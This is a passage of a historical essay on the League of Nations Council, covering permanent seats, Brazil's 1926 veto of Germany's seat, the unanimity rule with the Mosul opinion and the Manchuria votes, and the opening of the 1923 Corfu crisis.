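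Haass and Kupchan rely on the long peace after 1815, which they credit largely to the Concert's informality and its inclusion of ideological rivals. Their argument therefore depends on the view that shared rules and restraint kept the peace. If Slantchev is right, their plan omits the main cause, because the powers that consulted each other in the Concert had just negotiated a set of borders, and the strongest of them were content with the result. Today, by contrast, Russia is fighting to change its border with Ukraine, and China claims Taiwan.

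Braumoeller also said in the interview that the disputes over Ukraine and Taiwan were hard to settle because the parties disagreed about what kind of international order they wanted to live in, which is harder to divide than land. He said that including China in a concert would require Western governments to overlook its treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Still, he took the original Concert as evidence that major powers can put peace ahead of ideology, at least when a few rulers make the decisions.

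In December 2025, Defense One reported that an unpublished version of the United States' National Security Strategy proposed a "Core 5" of China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. The White House denied that any such version existed. Earlier that year, the political scientist Stacie Goddard had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that President Trump's diplomacy resembled the Concert. She described his diplomacy as collusion among great powers and warned that such collusion was unlikely to be stable.

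The case for a group of powers chosen mainly for their size rests on the view that predominant powers kept the peace. But Britain and Russia could show restraint in Europe before 1853 because neither wanted much more territory there. Russia's war in Ukraine makes it a poor candidate for the same role today.

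## Permanent seats on the League Council and the 1926 crisis over Germany's admission

In the Concert of Europe, a state became a great power when the other great powers began to treat it as one. The League's founders had to identify the privileged states in a treaty and provide a way to add more, and the procedure they chose gave the Council's elected members a vote. In March 1926 Brazil, which held an elected seat, blocked a permanent seat for Germany, delaying Germany's admission to the League by six months.

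### How the small states won four seats

Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the United States ran the Paris peace conference, which opened in January 1919. Each took two seats on most of its committees, leaving five for all the other states together. Nineteen smaller states protested. According to The Spectator (1919), the French prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, reminded them that the five powers had twelve million men under arms the previous November and could have arranged the settlement without them.

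British plans for the League resembled the Concert of Europe. Gidney (2020), in *From Balfour to Boris*, compares the official British plan, the Phillimore report, to the great-power congresses that followed Napoleon's defeat. *Size of the Executive*, a press report from Paris on 7 February 1919, describes a British proposal for an executive made up only of the five great powers, with smaller states called in when their own interests were at stake. The great powers had made a similar promise to consult other states in 1818.

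The first draft before the commission on the League was a little more generous, giving all the other states two seats between them. Florence Wilson's *Documentary History of the Treaty of Peace* traces the argument in the commission's minutes. Every smaller state on the commission objected, led by Paul Hymans, the Belgian foreign minister, who wanted the small powers to have five seats, as many as the great powers. Lord Robert Cecil, a British delegate, opposed any increase. According to 1914-1918-online, Hymans told him, "What you propose is a revival of the Holy Alliance of unhallowed memory." The Holy Alliance was an 1815 pact between the Russian, Austrian and Prussian monarchs, which liberals associated with the armies that later put down revolutions.

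The Serbian delegate suggested four seats. Léon Bourgeois of France supported him because four seats would leave the great powers a majority of one. Cecil gave way on the number but insisted that decisions be unanimous, and the commission later adopted that rule at his suggestion. Epitácio Pessoa of Brazil also accepted four seats but did not want the Assembly to choose who filled them.

Hymans then proposed that the delegates of all the member states elect all nine Council members, on condition that each great power was among them. Cecil answered that the Council's decisions would lose authority if the great powers did not appoint their own representatives, and Hymans withdrew the idea. Others later wanted to go further and abolish permanent seats. According to a League of Nations booklet on the Council (1938), they argued that the Assembly would normally elect the great powers anyway, but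 could pass over one that obstructed international cooperation. Defenders of permanent seats replied that the Council had to represent the League as a whole, not just whichever party had a majority. Both sides thus agreed that permanent seats mainly protected a great power when it was unpopular.

Cecil was more generous to states without a Council seat. When the South African delegate, Jan Smuts, asked whether a state called in to discuss its own affairs would have a vote, Cecil said it should, because the League ought not to dispose of a state's rights or command its soldiers without its consent. The Dutch had asked for something similar in London in 1831 but did not get it.

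The final text of Article 4 gave seats to the five principal powers and to four members chosen by the Assembly. Belgium, Brazil, Greece and Spain would fill the elected seats until the Assembly first voted. President Woodrow Wilson proposed these four on 28 April 1919. Portugal, which had fought in the war, objected to the choice of Spain, which had not.

A second paragraph allowed the Council to name more permanent members. Cecil had suggested it with Germany and Russia in mind, but the drafters used general terms to avoid mentioning either country. At the request of the smaller states, they added that the number of elected seats could also grow. The paragraph did not require new permanent members to be great powers.

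### The Council's changing membership

The great powers never had their intended majority of one on the Council. The United States did not join the League, so the Council began with four permanent and four elected members. Every later enlargement except the one that admitted the Soviet Union added elected seats.

| From | Permanent members | Elected members | Total | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
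| January 1920 | 4 | 4 | 8 | Britain, France, Italy and Japan take permanent seats |
| January 1923 | 4 | 6 | 10 | Two more elected members take their seats |
| September 1926 | 5 | 9 | 14 | Germany enters; three more elected seats |
| October 1933 | 5 | 10 | 15 | One more elected seat |
| September 1934 | 6 | 10 | 16 | The Soviet Union enters |
| March 1935 | 5 | 10 | 15 | Japan's withdrawal takes effect |
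| October 1935 | 4 | 10 | 14 | Germany's withdrawal takes effect |
| October 1936 | 4 | 11 | 15 | One more elected seat |

The table counts Japan and Germany until they legally ceased to be members, although both stopped attending the Council in 1933.

Britain and France proposed the 1922 enlargement of the Council, which added two elected seats, filled by Sweden and Uruguay the following January. They argued that the League had grown and that two more seats would make it easier to distribute seats among regions. They did not mind that elected members would now outnumber permanent ones, because the Council decided almost everything unanimously and nobody could outvote a great power. The Dutch protested that one enlargement would lead to others.

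The Assembly chose the Council's elected members each year, but it nearly always re-elected the sitting ones. Greece lost its seat in the 1920 election and China in the 1923 election, but Belgium, Brazil and Spain served continuously from 1920 to 1926. A League committee warned in 1921 that unlimited re-election might turn elected seats into permanent ones. That October the Assembly passed an amendment to Article 4 that would let it fix terms of office and limit re-election, but the amendment could not take effect until every state on the Council had ratified it. Spain, which hoped to keep winning re-election until it received a permanent seat, withheld its ratification for almost five years.

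### The vote Germany needed

Joining the League took only a two-thirds vote in the Assembly. For a permanent seat, the Council also had to name the state a permanent member, and a majority of the Assembly had to approve. Under Article 5, the Council's decision required the agreement of every Council member represented at the meeting.

By 1926 the Council had ten members, six of them elected. Britain and France had been right in 1922 that the unanimity rule protected them from the elected members, but it also gave each elected member they added the power to refuse them something they wanted. Brazil could not have kept Germany out of the League itself, but it could block the permanent seat that Germany had made a condition of joining.

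### Locarno and the rival claims

European governments initialled the Locarno agreements on 16 October 1925. Under the main treaty, Germany, France and Belgium accepted their common borders, and Britain and Italy guaranteed them. The agreements would take effect only when Germany joined the League. Few members disputed Germany's claim to a permanent seat, since it was a great power, but Germany expected to be the only new permanent member.

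Poland also wanted a permanent seat, and France supported it. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Foreign Minister Gustav Stresemann Addresses the General Assembly*, Germany saw Polish membership as an obstacle to its hopes of changing its eastern border. A permanent seat would have let Poland block Council decisions on the border for as long as it stayed in the League. *Delicate Issues Raised*, a press report from London, said in February 1926 that France was leading a movement to enlarge the Council to fifteen members to offset Germany's presence. In March, the Belgian foreign minister, Émile Vandervelde, denied that the new candidates were a counterweight to Germany.

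Spain and Brazil had wanted permanent seats for years, and China, which had been off the Council since the end of 1923, also claimed one. In a letter to his foreign minister (*Michael MacWhite to Desmond FitzGerald*, 1926), the Irish representative at Geneva explained how the claims depended on one another. Spain and Brazil would accept a permanent seat for Germany alone, but if anyone else received one, they wanted seats as well. Poland therefore proposed all three together. France and the Little Entente, an alliance of Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia, agreed, while Britain and Sweden seemed opposed.

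MacWhite worried that the elected members would lose their majority on the Council. They outnumbered the permanent members by six to four, and Germany's entry would make it six to five. If Poland, Spain and Brazil also became permanent members, there would be eight permanent members and six elected ones, even if other states filled the elected seats that Spain and Brazil gave up. He thought this would threaten the small states. The unanimity rule would still have protected any state on the Council, but fewer small states could expect to be on it.

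The British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, had made his own position difficult. The Auckland Star's *A League Setback* (1926) reported that Britain had promised Spain its support four years earlier, and that Chamberlain had assured the French prime minister, Aristide Briand, that he would consider a Polish application favourably. In his later defence, summarised by The Spectator, Chamberlain said he had never promised to support a permanent seat for Poland and had considered only a temporary one, provided it did not delay Germany's admission. He said a member of an earlier government had made the pledge to Spain.

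Sweden was the firmest opponent of new permanent seats for countries other than Germany. Its foreign minister, Östen Undén, was defending a principle that many small states shared, but Carlton (1968), in *Great Britain and the League Council Crisis of 1926*, points out that Sweden also had its own interest as a Baltic state, because it feared that a disappointed Germany would turn to an exclusive alliance with the Soviet Union. Germany also protested, and Lord D'Abernon, the British ambassador in Berlin, doubted in his diary that anyone would have stopped the enlargement without those protests.

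### Brazil's refusal in March

The Council called a special Assembly to admit Germany, and the delegates gathered in Geneva on 8 March 1926. The five main Locarno powers then held private meetings. Germany took part although it was not yet a League member, while Brazil, which sat on the Council, asked to attend and was flatly refused, according to the Auckland Star.

These talks put off the Spanish claim, but France would not drop its support for Poland. Undén offered to give up Sweden's elected seat so that Poland could have it. Others objected that this would replace a neutral with a French ally, so the Czechoslovak foreign minister, Edvard Beneš, offered his country's seat too. Poland would succeed Czechoslovakia, and the Netherlands or another neutral would succeed Sweden. The exchange would have kept the Council's size and political balance, with Germany still the only new permanent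 member.

The negotiators had almost agreed when Brazil's delegate, Afrânio de Mello Franco, declared that Brazil would veto Germany's seat unless Brazil received one too. Brazil made its formal application on 17 March.

Brazil's claim should not have been a complete surprise to Germany. When Brazil consented in writing to a permanent German seat, it added, according to Chamberlain, that no state could enter the Council merely by arrangement with another and that the whole League should discuss the matter. In the Auckland Star's version, Brazil had told Germany before Locarno that it intended to apply for a seat itself, and the other Council members learned this only in March.

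Chamberlain badly misjudged the situation. Carlton found that on 15 March Chamberlain still thought nobody would object to promising that Brazil and Spain would get permanent seats in the autumn. The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, reluctantly consented, but Sweden and Germany would never have agreed. Cecil, who was also in Geneva, quarrelled with Chamberlain over the negotiations and nearly resigned from the government.

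Ten other Latin American delegations cabled Brazil's government to dissociate themselves from the veto and ask it to give way. Before Brazil replied, Briand told the Assembly that the negotiations were over. The Council had to leave Germany outside, and on 18 March it appointed a committee to study its own composition. Its fifteen members were the ten Council states, Argentina, China, Switzerland, and two states that wanted Council seats, Germany and Poland.

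### Cecil's scheme for semi-permanent seats

The committee met in May under Giuseppe Motta of Switzerland. Cecil represented Britain, which now opposed any new permanent seat except Germany's. He proposed giving the disappointed states something between a permanent seat and an ordinary elected one.

The Assembly adopted the main rules on 15 September 1926. The Council would have nine elected members serving three-year terms, with a third retiring each year. A retiring member normally had to wait three years before standing again, but it could ask the Assembly in writing to declare it re-eligible. The Assembly would decide by secret ballot, without debate, and approval required two-thirds of the valid votes. The member then still had to win the ordinary election. No more than three members re-elected this way could sit on the Council at once.

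Delegates called the states that regularly benefited from this rule "semi-permanent members". Unlike the permanent members, they had to keep the support of two-thirds of the Assembly.

The scheme suited Poland, which could expect to stay on the Council without a permanent seat, and Germany, because Poland's position depended on other states' votes. Spain and Brazil were less satisfied, and the Auckland Star's *League of Nations* (1926) named them as the only two states to enter reservations at the May session. The committee also agreed unanimously that three of the nine elected seats should go to Latin America, which had held two since 1923.

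### Germany enters, and two members leave

On 10 June the Council approved the committee's principles. The same day, Brazil gave up its elected seat and announced that it would leave the League. The New Zealand Herald's *Germany and League* (1926) reports that Mello Franco gathered his papers to leave the Council table three times, but stayed each time for another colleague's speech. Almost every member appealed to Brazil to reconsider. Its two years' notice expired in June 1928, and it never rejoined.

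Spain removed a different obstacle at that meeting when its delegate said that it would now ratify the 1921 amendment, since it did not expect to stand for election to the Council in the existing circumstances. The amendment came into force on 29 July, just in time for the Assembly to adopt Cecil's rules by a two-thirds vote.

Spain continued to ask for a permanent seat, and its dictator, General Miguel Primo de Rivera, threatened to leave the League if it did not get one. According to TIME, Spain had also instructed its delegate to veto Germany's seat, as Brazil had done. On 4 September The Spectator (1926) reported that Britain had held firm, apparently with success, and that Spain would have to accept semi-permanent membership. Spain rejected this and gave notice of withdrawal that month.

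The Council voted on Germany's seat on 4 September. The League's attendance lists show no delegate from Brazil or Spain at that session. The eight remaining members voted for Germany's seat and for three more elected seats, and because Article 5 counted only the members represented at the meeting, the decision was unanimous. If Spain had sent a delegate and voted no, Germany would have had to wait again.

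Four days later the Assembly approved everything unanimously, but with some discomfort. It could decide freely on Germany's admission to the League, but the Council had tied Germany's permanent seat to the new elected seats, so delegates could not reject the elected seats without also rejecting the permanent one. Fridtjof Nansen, the Norwegian delegate, asked whether this violated Article 4 and worried about the precedent, but he did not vote against it. The German foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, addressed the Assembly on 10 September.

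On 16 September the Assembly elected the nine members:

- Chile, Poland and Romania for three years
- China, Colombia and the Netherlands for two years
- Belgium, Czechoslovakia and Salvador for one year

Only Poland was also declared re-eligible at once. It kept its seat through the elections of 1929, 1932 and 1935.

In March 1928, before Spain's notice of withdrawal expired, the Council asked both Spain and Brazil to return, and Spain agreed. The Assembly elected Spain to the Council that September and declared it re-eligible the same day, then did so again in 1931 and 1934. Spain thus accepted the semi-permanent seat it had refused two years earlier. It held this position until 20 September 1937, during the Spanish Civil War, when it failed to win the necessary two-thirds in a vote that permanent members did not face. Its prime minister, Juan Negrín, had presided over the Council's session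 the week before.

### Brazil's motives

Many people in 1926 assumed that Brazil was acting for someone else. In May, without offering evidence, the Auckland Star (1926) called Brazil a "lay figure", or dummy, for the Italian dictator Benito Mussolini, and suspected him of prompting Spain's claim too. Others blamed the Roman Catholic Church. The Vatican denied any part in the veto, according to Church Times' *100 years ago* (2026), which reprints an item from that April with a note that Brazil had acted "for reasons of its own".

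*Brazil and the league council crisis of 1926* (2007) also rejects the theory that another state was using Brazil. It argues that Brazil had pursued its own aims at Geneva for years, and that the collision with Germany's application was more an unfortunate coincidence than malice. The order of events supports this, since Pessoa had objected in 1919 to the Assembly electing small states, Chile had proposed a permanent seat for Brazil in 1921, and Brazil had stated its reservation about Germany's seat before the crisis. Another government may have encouraged the veto, but Brazil had wanted a permanent seat long before Germany applied.

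Brazil was prepared to leave the League without a permanent seat partly because of the prestige attached to it. Brazil already had a full vote on the Council and had won re-election every year, so a permanent seat would have given it no new power over any particular decision, but would have ranked it with the great powers. The seat also had practical value, because the 1921 amendment allowed the Assembly to make elected members take turns, and only a permanent seat would fully protect Brazil from losing its place. Cecil's scheme offered partial protection, but to benefit from it Brazil would have needed votes from many of the states it had angered in March.

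Brazil said it was acting for the Americas. In a memorandum of June 1926, quoted in the New Zealand Herald, it complained of "an unjust inequality and inferiority of America's position compared with Europe". With the United States absent, no American state had a permanent seat, while three European states did and Germany would be the fourth. Brazil warned that the League was becoming an organisation of great powers, nearly all of them European. It added that, at the last moment, the other members had invented the rule against permanent seats for smaller states.

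The memorandum was right that the text of the Covenant did not restrict new permanent seats to great powers. Britain and France had written in 1922 that the League should allow for more permanent members. Cecil and his colleagues had meant the paragraph for Germany and Russia, but they avoided naming either country, so any state could claim to qualify.

Brazil's claim to represent the Americas was a better argument for giving the region a permanent seat than for giving that seat to Brazil. Nobody had chosen Brazil to speak for the continent. The one time the other Latin American delegations acted together, they asked Brazil to withdraw its veto, and most of them later preferred three elected seats that they could share. On this evidence, Brazil mainly wanted a rank it had long sought, and representing the Americas was its strongest public argument.

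### What the settlement cost

The six-month delay probably did less harm than people feared. Germany signed a treaty with the Soviet Union on 24 April 1926, and some British and French observers blamed this on the failure in Geneva. Carlton cites later research concluding that the failure hastened the treaty but did not cause it. He also finds no support for the view that Poland's diplomatic disappointments helped cause the coup there that May. The Locarno agreements came into force when Germany joined the League.

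The crisis left the Council larger, with fourteen members instead of ten. Critics said this would slow its work and make agreement harder to reach. In its 1938 booklet, the League replied that the Council had always reached unanimity when the Covenant required it. That claim is hard to reconcile with March 1926, when the Council gave up on Germany's seat because one member would not agree. It also leaves out the proposals that governments never brought to a vote because they expected a refusal.

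Between 1926 and 1929, Briand, Chamberlain and Stresemann settled much of the Council's important business in private talks during its sessions. Smaller members resented this, as Brazil had resented the closed meetings in March 1926. The extra seats put more states on the Council but did not bring them into these talks.

The new seats also failed to satisfy the states still outside the Council. By custom, regional and political groups held most of them and rotated them among their members. Latin America had three seats, and Asia, the British Dominions, the Little Entente and the former neutrals had one each. Spain and Poland took the other two. States that belonged to no group had almost no chance of election. Portugal complained about this in 1931, when it counted ten to fifteen such states. In 1933 the Assembly created a temporary tenth seat, which Portugal won. In 1936 a committee proposed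 an eleventh seat, so that Asia could have two. Portugal calculated that fourteen ungrouped European states would then share one seat, so each could expect a three-year term every 42 years.

The group system gave some states a better chance than they had before 1926. The Irish Free State, whose envoy had feared for the small countries, sat on the Council from 1930 to 1933. China lost votes on re-eligibility in 1928, 1930 and 1934 but won one in October 1936, after arguing that Asia needed better representation now that Japan had left.

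The Council lost more standing among the states of the Americas. It had more Latin American members after Brazil left than before, but it had lost the region's largest country, and no country in the Americas ever held a permanent seat. The League's members had accepted that loss to bring in Germany, which gave notice of withdrawal in October 1933, seven years after joining. By the end of 1935, three of the seven states that had been entitled to permanent seats at some point since 1920 were outside the League: Germany, Japan and the United States.

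## Unanimity, and when a state's vote in its own dispute was not counted

Brazil could keep Germany off the Council in March 1926 because the unanimity rule in Article 5 gave every Council member a veto, whether or not it was a great power. The same rule applied in the Assembly. The Covenant made several exceptions, and the most important concerned parties to a dispute. A great power could not veto a report against itself under Article 15, but it could under Article 11, which governments used more often.

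### Procedure, abstention and expulsion

Article 5 allowed a majority to decide matters of procedure, including the appointment of committees to investigate particular questions. It did not define procedure any further, so whether a state had a veto could depend on a ruling from the chair.

In October 1931, the Council wanted the United States, which was not a League member, to join its talks on Japan's occupation of Manchuria. Time's *international world waltz* reports that the Japanese delegate, Kenkichi Yoshizawa, objected to the invitation and said it required unanimity. Aristide Briand of France, who was presiding, ruled that inviting a guest was a matter of procedure. Yoshizawa still objected after three and a half hours of argument, and Briand declared the matter "Decided unanimously, excepting for one vote." An American consul then took a seat at the table.

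By abstaining, governments could withhold support without using their veto. On a strict reading of Article 5, a delegate who abstained had not agreed. But the Assembly's rules of procedure treated abstaining delegates as not present, and the Council also disregarded abstentions.

In December 1939, the Council expelled the Soviet Union under Article 16(4). Any Council member except the Soviet Union could have blocked the expulsion by voting no. According to the Office of the Historian, China, Greece and Yugoslavia abstained, and Iran and Peru were absent. China was receiving Soviet arms for its war against Japan, so it had good reason not to vote for expulsion. By abstaining instead of voting no, it let the Council record a unanimous decision.

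### Japan's racial equality amendment

The commission that drafted the Covenant in 1919 applied unanimity to its own work, and a Japanese proposal failed as a result. On 11 April the Japanese delegates asked the commission to add a phrase to the preamble endorsing the equality of nations and the just treatment of their nationals. Unlike a clause they had proposed earlier, the phrase did not mention race, but Britain still opposed it, largely because Australia feared for its restrictions on Asian immigration.

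Eleven of the 17 delegates present voted for the amendment, including the French and the Italians. President Wilson, who was chairing, ruled that it had failed because the vote was not unanimous. Ferdinand Larnaude, a French delegate, pointed out that a majority had supported it. Wilson answered that the amendment had met strong opposition, and that the commission had accepted a majority decision only once, in choosing the League's seat, because it could not have settled that question otherwise.

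Wilson's ruling matched the rule the commission was writing for the League. His remark about strong opposition suggests he also cared who was objecting, since the League could hardly start without the British Empire. Japan was one of the five powers running the peace conference, but this did not help it against the British Empire, which was also one of the five.

### How Article 15 removed the parties' veto

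Any party to a serious dispute between League members could bring it to the Council under Article 15 by notifying the Secretary-General. The Council first tried to arrange a settlement. If it failed, it had to publish a report stating the facts and its recommendations. The Council could adopt this report by a simple majority, but the report's legal effect depended on how many members agreed.

Under paragraph 6, if every Council member other than the parties accepted the report, all League members promised not to go to war with a party that complied with it. If any of those Council members refused, paragraph 7 applied, and League members kept the right to take whatever action they considered necessary "for the maintenance of right and justice". Article 12 still required them to wait three months after the report before going to war.

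If a great power and its small neighbour brought a dispute to a Council of 14 on which both sat, their own votes would not count, leaving twelve. If all twelve backed a report in the neighbour's favour and the neighbour complied with it, the great power could not lawfully attack. If eleven were in favour and one was against, the Council could still publish the report, but the neighbour would lose this protection once the three months had passed. The great power could not prevent unanimity with its own vote, but a single friendly member could. In the Manchurian dispute, Guatemala would have had more formal power over such a report than Japan, whose vote would not have counted.

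The Council could also refer a dispute to the Assembly, and had to do so if either party asked within 14 days of the dispute's submission. Under paragraph 10, an Assembly report had the same force as a unanimous Council report if all the Council members and a majority of the other League members supported it, again not counting the parties. Any Council member could therefore block an Assembly report on other states' disputes, which a state without a Council seat could not do alone, and permanent members held this veto for as long as they kept their seats.

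Even a unanimous Council had limited power under Article 15. It could make no recommendation if it found that the dispute concerned a matter that international law left solely to one party's domestic jurisdiction. Its reports contained only recommendations, which the losing party did not have to carry out. But if that party went to war against a party that had complied, it broke the Covenant, and the other members had to cut off trade with it under Article 16.

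### The gap in Article 11

Governments usually preferred Article 11, which declared any war or threat of war "a matter of concern to the whole League". Any member could have the Secretary-General call a Council meeting at once, and the League could then take whatever action seemed "wise and effectual". A government could use the article without accusing anyone of breaking the Covenant, and the Council could mediate without preparing a formal report.

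But Article 11 did not mention the parties' votes. The Council therefore applied Article 5's general rule of unanimity, and each party could block a resolution on its own dispute. Even a party without a Council seat could do this, because it sat as a member while the Council discussed its affairs.

There was a reasonable case for counting the disputing states' votes under Article 11. Mediation works only if both sides accept the result, so counting their votes made little difference when the Council was mediating. Excluding them would also have let the Council take almost any action against a state without the inquiry and report that Article 15 required. However, Article 11 also covered wars that had already begun, and an invader was unlikely to vote for a resolution calling for its withdrawal.

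League members had seen a similar gap in Article 16, which did not specify who would decide whether a state had gone to war illegally. In 1921 the Assembly adopted an amendment under which the Council would give an opinion, without counting the votes of the accused state or the state it had attacked. The amendment never came into force because too few members ratified it. In October 1935, when the Council considered Italy's invasion of Ethiopia, its president asked the members one by one whether they agreed that Italy had broken the Covenant.

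### The Mosul frontier and the Permanent Court

In 1925 the Council asked the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League's court at The Hague, whether the parties to a dispute could vote on it. The case concerned Mosul, a former Ottoman province that British troops had occupied. Britain wanted the province for Iraq, which it governed under a League mandate, and Turkey wanted it back.

Britain and Turkey had agreed in Article 3 of the Treaty of Lausanne, signed in July 1923, to settle the frontier between themselves within nine months or have the dispute go to the Council. They failed to settle it, and the Council sent a commission of inquiry. In September 1925, after the commission had reported, the two governments disagreed about what they had accepted. Britain said the Council could impose a frontier, while Turkey said it could only help the parties reach one. The Council asked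 the Court which reading was correct, whether its decision had to be unanimous and whether the parties could vote.

Turkey declined to appear before the Court, saying that the questions were political. In its advisory opinion of 21 November, the Court held that the Council's decision would bind both states, because they had agreed in the treaty to obtain a final frontier. The Court reasoned that a frontier had to be definite, so someone else had to draw it if the parties could not agree on one.

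The Court started from the rule of unanimity. It found no exception in Article 5 that covered the case, and thought the rule suited a body like the Council. The judges wrote that it was "hardly conceivable" that the Council would decide questions of world peace over the objections of a minority that would bear most of the consequences. This reasoning came close to an argument for great-power privilege, although the rule protected every member.

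The Court then qualified the unanimity rule. Under several clauses of the Covenant, the parties' votes did not count towards unanimity in the Council, and the judges saw in these clauses the "well-known rule that no one can be judge in his own suit". Counting those votes would have given Britain and Turkey a veto over the frontier and defeated the purpose of sending the dispute to the Council. The Court concluded that both could join the discussion and vote, but that their votes would not count towards unanimity.

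When the Council discussed the opinion on 8 December, the Turkish delegate, Munir Bey, argued that it could adopt the opinion only with Turkey's agreement. The Council overruled him and adopted the opinion unanimously, applying the disputed rule in the vote to accept that rule. The Spectator (1925) reported that the British representative did not vote, and that Munir Bey voted "ostentatiously" but the Council ignored his vote.

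Eight days later, the Council awarded nearly all of Mosul to Iraq at a meeting the Turkish representatives refused to attend. The Council required Britain to keep the mandate for up to 25 years, or until Iraq joined the League, according to The Spectator's *NEWS OF THE WEEK* (1925). Turkey accepted the frontier, with a slight change, in a treaty with Britain in June 1926.

In *Judicial imperialism and the PCIJ’s interpretation of the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2019), the lawyer Valentin Jeutner criticises the opinion. He notes that the British foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, had assured the Turks during the Lausanne negotiations that the Council could reach no decision without their consent. Jeutner also argues that Article 15 was a poor model for a binding decision because it excluded the parties' votes only for recommendations. In his view, the rule against judging one's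 own case belongs in courts, and the politicians on the Council were not judges. Hersch Lauterpacht, a leading international lawyer of the period, called the opinion a "bold piece of judicial legislation" but praised it for serving the Covenant's purpose.

Jeutner's points about Curzon's promise and the binding effect are strong. His objection to using a judicial rule in a political body is weaker, because Articles 15 and 16 of the Covenant already contained such a rule.

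The opinion did not settle what should happen under Article 11, because it interpreted one treaty, under which the Court thought both parties had accepted a binding decision in advance. The headnote to the published case, the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Interpretation of the Treaty of Lausanne, Article 3, paragraph 2* (1925), describes the Council as acting "outside its normal province". A state that came before the Council under Article 11 had made no such promise, though the judges' broader reasoning could have applied to it too.

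### The votes of October 1931 and February 1933

China appealed to the Council under Article 11 in September 1931, after Japanese troops began to occupy Manchuria. On 30 September Japan and the other members adopted a resolution that recorded Japan's promise to withdraw its troops to the zone along its railway as the safety of Japanese residents allowed. The resolution set no deadline.

The Council voted on a stronger text on 24 October. The draft, as printed in League of Nations (1931), called on Japan to begin withdrawing its troops immediately and finish before the Council met again on 16 November. China was to protect Japanese residents in the evacuated areas and let representatives of other powers observe its arrangements. Direct negotiations would begin once the troops had left. Japan wanted China to agree first on the basic principles of their relations, and its own draft received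 only one vote.

Thirteen members voted for the Council's draft, and Japan voted against it. The press report *NO AGREEMENT* (Papers Past) lists the thirteen as Britain, China, France, Germany, Guatemala, the Irish Free State, Italy, Norway, Panama, Peru, Poland, Spain and Yugoslavia. The table shows the effect of this vote under Article 11, the effect it would have had on a report under Article 15, and how the Assembly later counted its own vote on a different text.

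| Rule | Votes cast | Votes that counted | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11, Council, 24 October 1931 | 13 to 1 | 13 to 1 | The resolution fails, because Japan's agreement is necessary |
| Article 15(6), if the Council had cast the same votes on a report | 13 to 1 | 12 to 0, without China and Japan | The report is unanimous, and members may not go to war with a party that complies |
| Article 15(10), Assembly, 24 February 1933 | 42 to 1 | 41 to 0, without China and Japan | The report has the same force as a unanimous Council report |

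Two days after the October vote, the Irish delegate, Seán Lester, reported to Dublin that the Council had not reached the unanimity Article 11 required, so the resolution did not bind the parties (Lester, 1931, *Letter from Seán Lester to Joseph P. Walshe (Dublin)*). Japan's September promise still stood because Japan had voted for the September resolution. Lester thought Japan had suffered "a heavy moral defeat", which might improve matters before the Council met again, but Japan did not withdraw its troops.

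The Council could have argued from the Mosul opinion that Japan's vote did not count, but it chose not to. Counting the vote was a defensible reading of the Covenant, since Japan had never agreed to let the Council decide the matter. Adopting the resolution would also have given the Council a deadline it had no agreed means of enforcing.

China invoked Article 15 in its dispute with Japan in January 1932, and the dispute then went to the Assembly. By February 1933 the League had 57 members, 14 of them on the Council. The votes of China and Japan did not count, so an Assembly report needed the support of the other 12 Council members and at least 22 of the 43 states outside the Council. All 12 supported it, as did 29 of the 43. Siam abstained, and 13 members did not take part. Paul Hymans of Belgium, who was presiding, declared the report unanimously adopted.

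The report recommended that Japanese troops withdraw to the railway zone and that China regain its authority over Manchuria. Japan could no longer prevent the report's adoption, but it did not have to carry out the recommendations. If China complied with them, Japan was bound not to go to war with China. Japan instead gave notice that it would leave the League.

### Paralysis or private bargaining

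Unanimity delayed the League's judgment on Manchuria, but the members' unwillingness to enforce that judgment mattered more. The October 1931 vote is probably the best evidence that unanimity paralysed the League, since twelve outside governments agreed that Japan should withdraw its troops and Japan alone blocked them. But it could do so only because the dispute was still before the Council under Article 11. China could have invoked Article 15 in September but waited four months. Japan could not veto the Assembly's 1933 decision, yet it kept its army in Manchuria.

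Unanimity affected where governments bargained. The Council had existed for almost twelve years when it voted on the October draft, and Lester could find no earlier case of a roll-call vote on a draft resolution at a public meeting. Public votes were of little use to a body that needed everyone's agreement, so members normally negotiated until all could accept a text, or dropped the matter.

That autumn, the Council held secret meetings without China and Japan. At one of them, the members agreed to ask their governments to remind both countries of the 1928 Pact of Paris, in which they had renounced war as an instrument of policy. Each government could send its own telegram, so Japan could not block the appeal. According to Time, the Council also privately sent the Japanese foreign minister, Baron Shidehara, a "forecast" of ten recommendations it might make. Yoshizawa got Briand out of bed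 at one in the morning to tell him that Japan would reject them.

Small states had some part in these talks. Lester told Dublin that he had intervened two or three times in secret meetings, almost as much as Italy or Germany and more than any elected member except Spain. But he called his contribution very small, and blamed this partly on a "Committee of Five" that handled some of the business separately. China had a vote at public meetings but no seat in the private ones, where other governments discussed the occupation of its territory. Japan was also absent, but because its army held that territory, the others had to ask what it would accept.

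The Council sought Japan's consent before sending a commission of inquiry to Manchuria, although Article 5 arguably allowed it to appoint one by majority vote, as a matter of procedure. Papers Past's *THE LEAGUE COUNCIL* reported on 20 November that Briand had obtained Yoshizawa's agreement in principle before the Council met in private, without either party, to discuss the plan. The Council approved the commission unanimously on 10 December, with Japan voting in favour. The investigators would have to travel through territory that Japanese troops controlled, so they needed Japan's cooperation, which a majority vote could not secure.

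## Corfu, 1923: moving a dispute from the League to the Conference of Ambassadors

Article 15 took away a great power's vote on its own dispute only if the League handled the dispute. In August 1923 Italy bombarded and occupied the Greek island of Corfu. Greece appealed to the League Council, but Italy refused to let the Council judge the dispute. Within a week the Conference of Ambassadors, a smaller body in Paris on which Italy had a seat and Greece did not, had set the terms of a settlement. Italy left the island at the end of September and received 50 million lire from Greece.

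### Two bodies with a claim to the case

The Allies had set up the Conference of Ambassadors in Paris in 1919 to settle details that arose in carrying out the peace treaties. On Albanian matters it acted for the governments of the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan, according to the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Question of the Monastery of Saint-Naoum (Albanian Frontier)* (1924). The same four governments held the permanent seats on the League Council, but at the Conference they met in private, without the Council's six elected members.

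A commission under the Conference of Ambassadors was marking out the border between Greece and Albania, and General Enrico Tellini led its Italian delegation. On the morning of 27 August 1923, gunmen ambushed his car on Greek territory near Kakavia and killed him and his Italian colleagues. Nobody established who the gunmen were.

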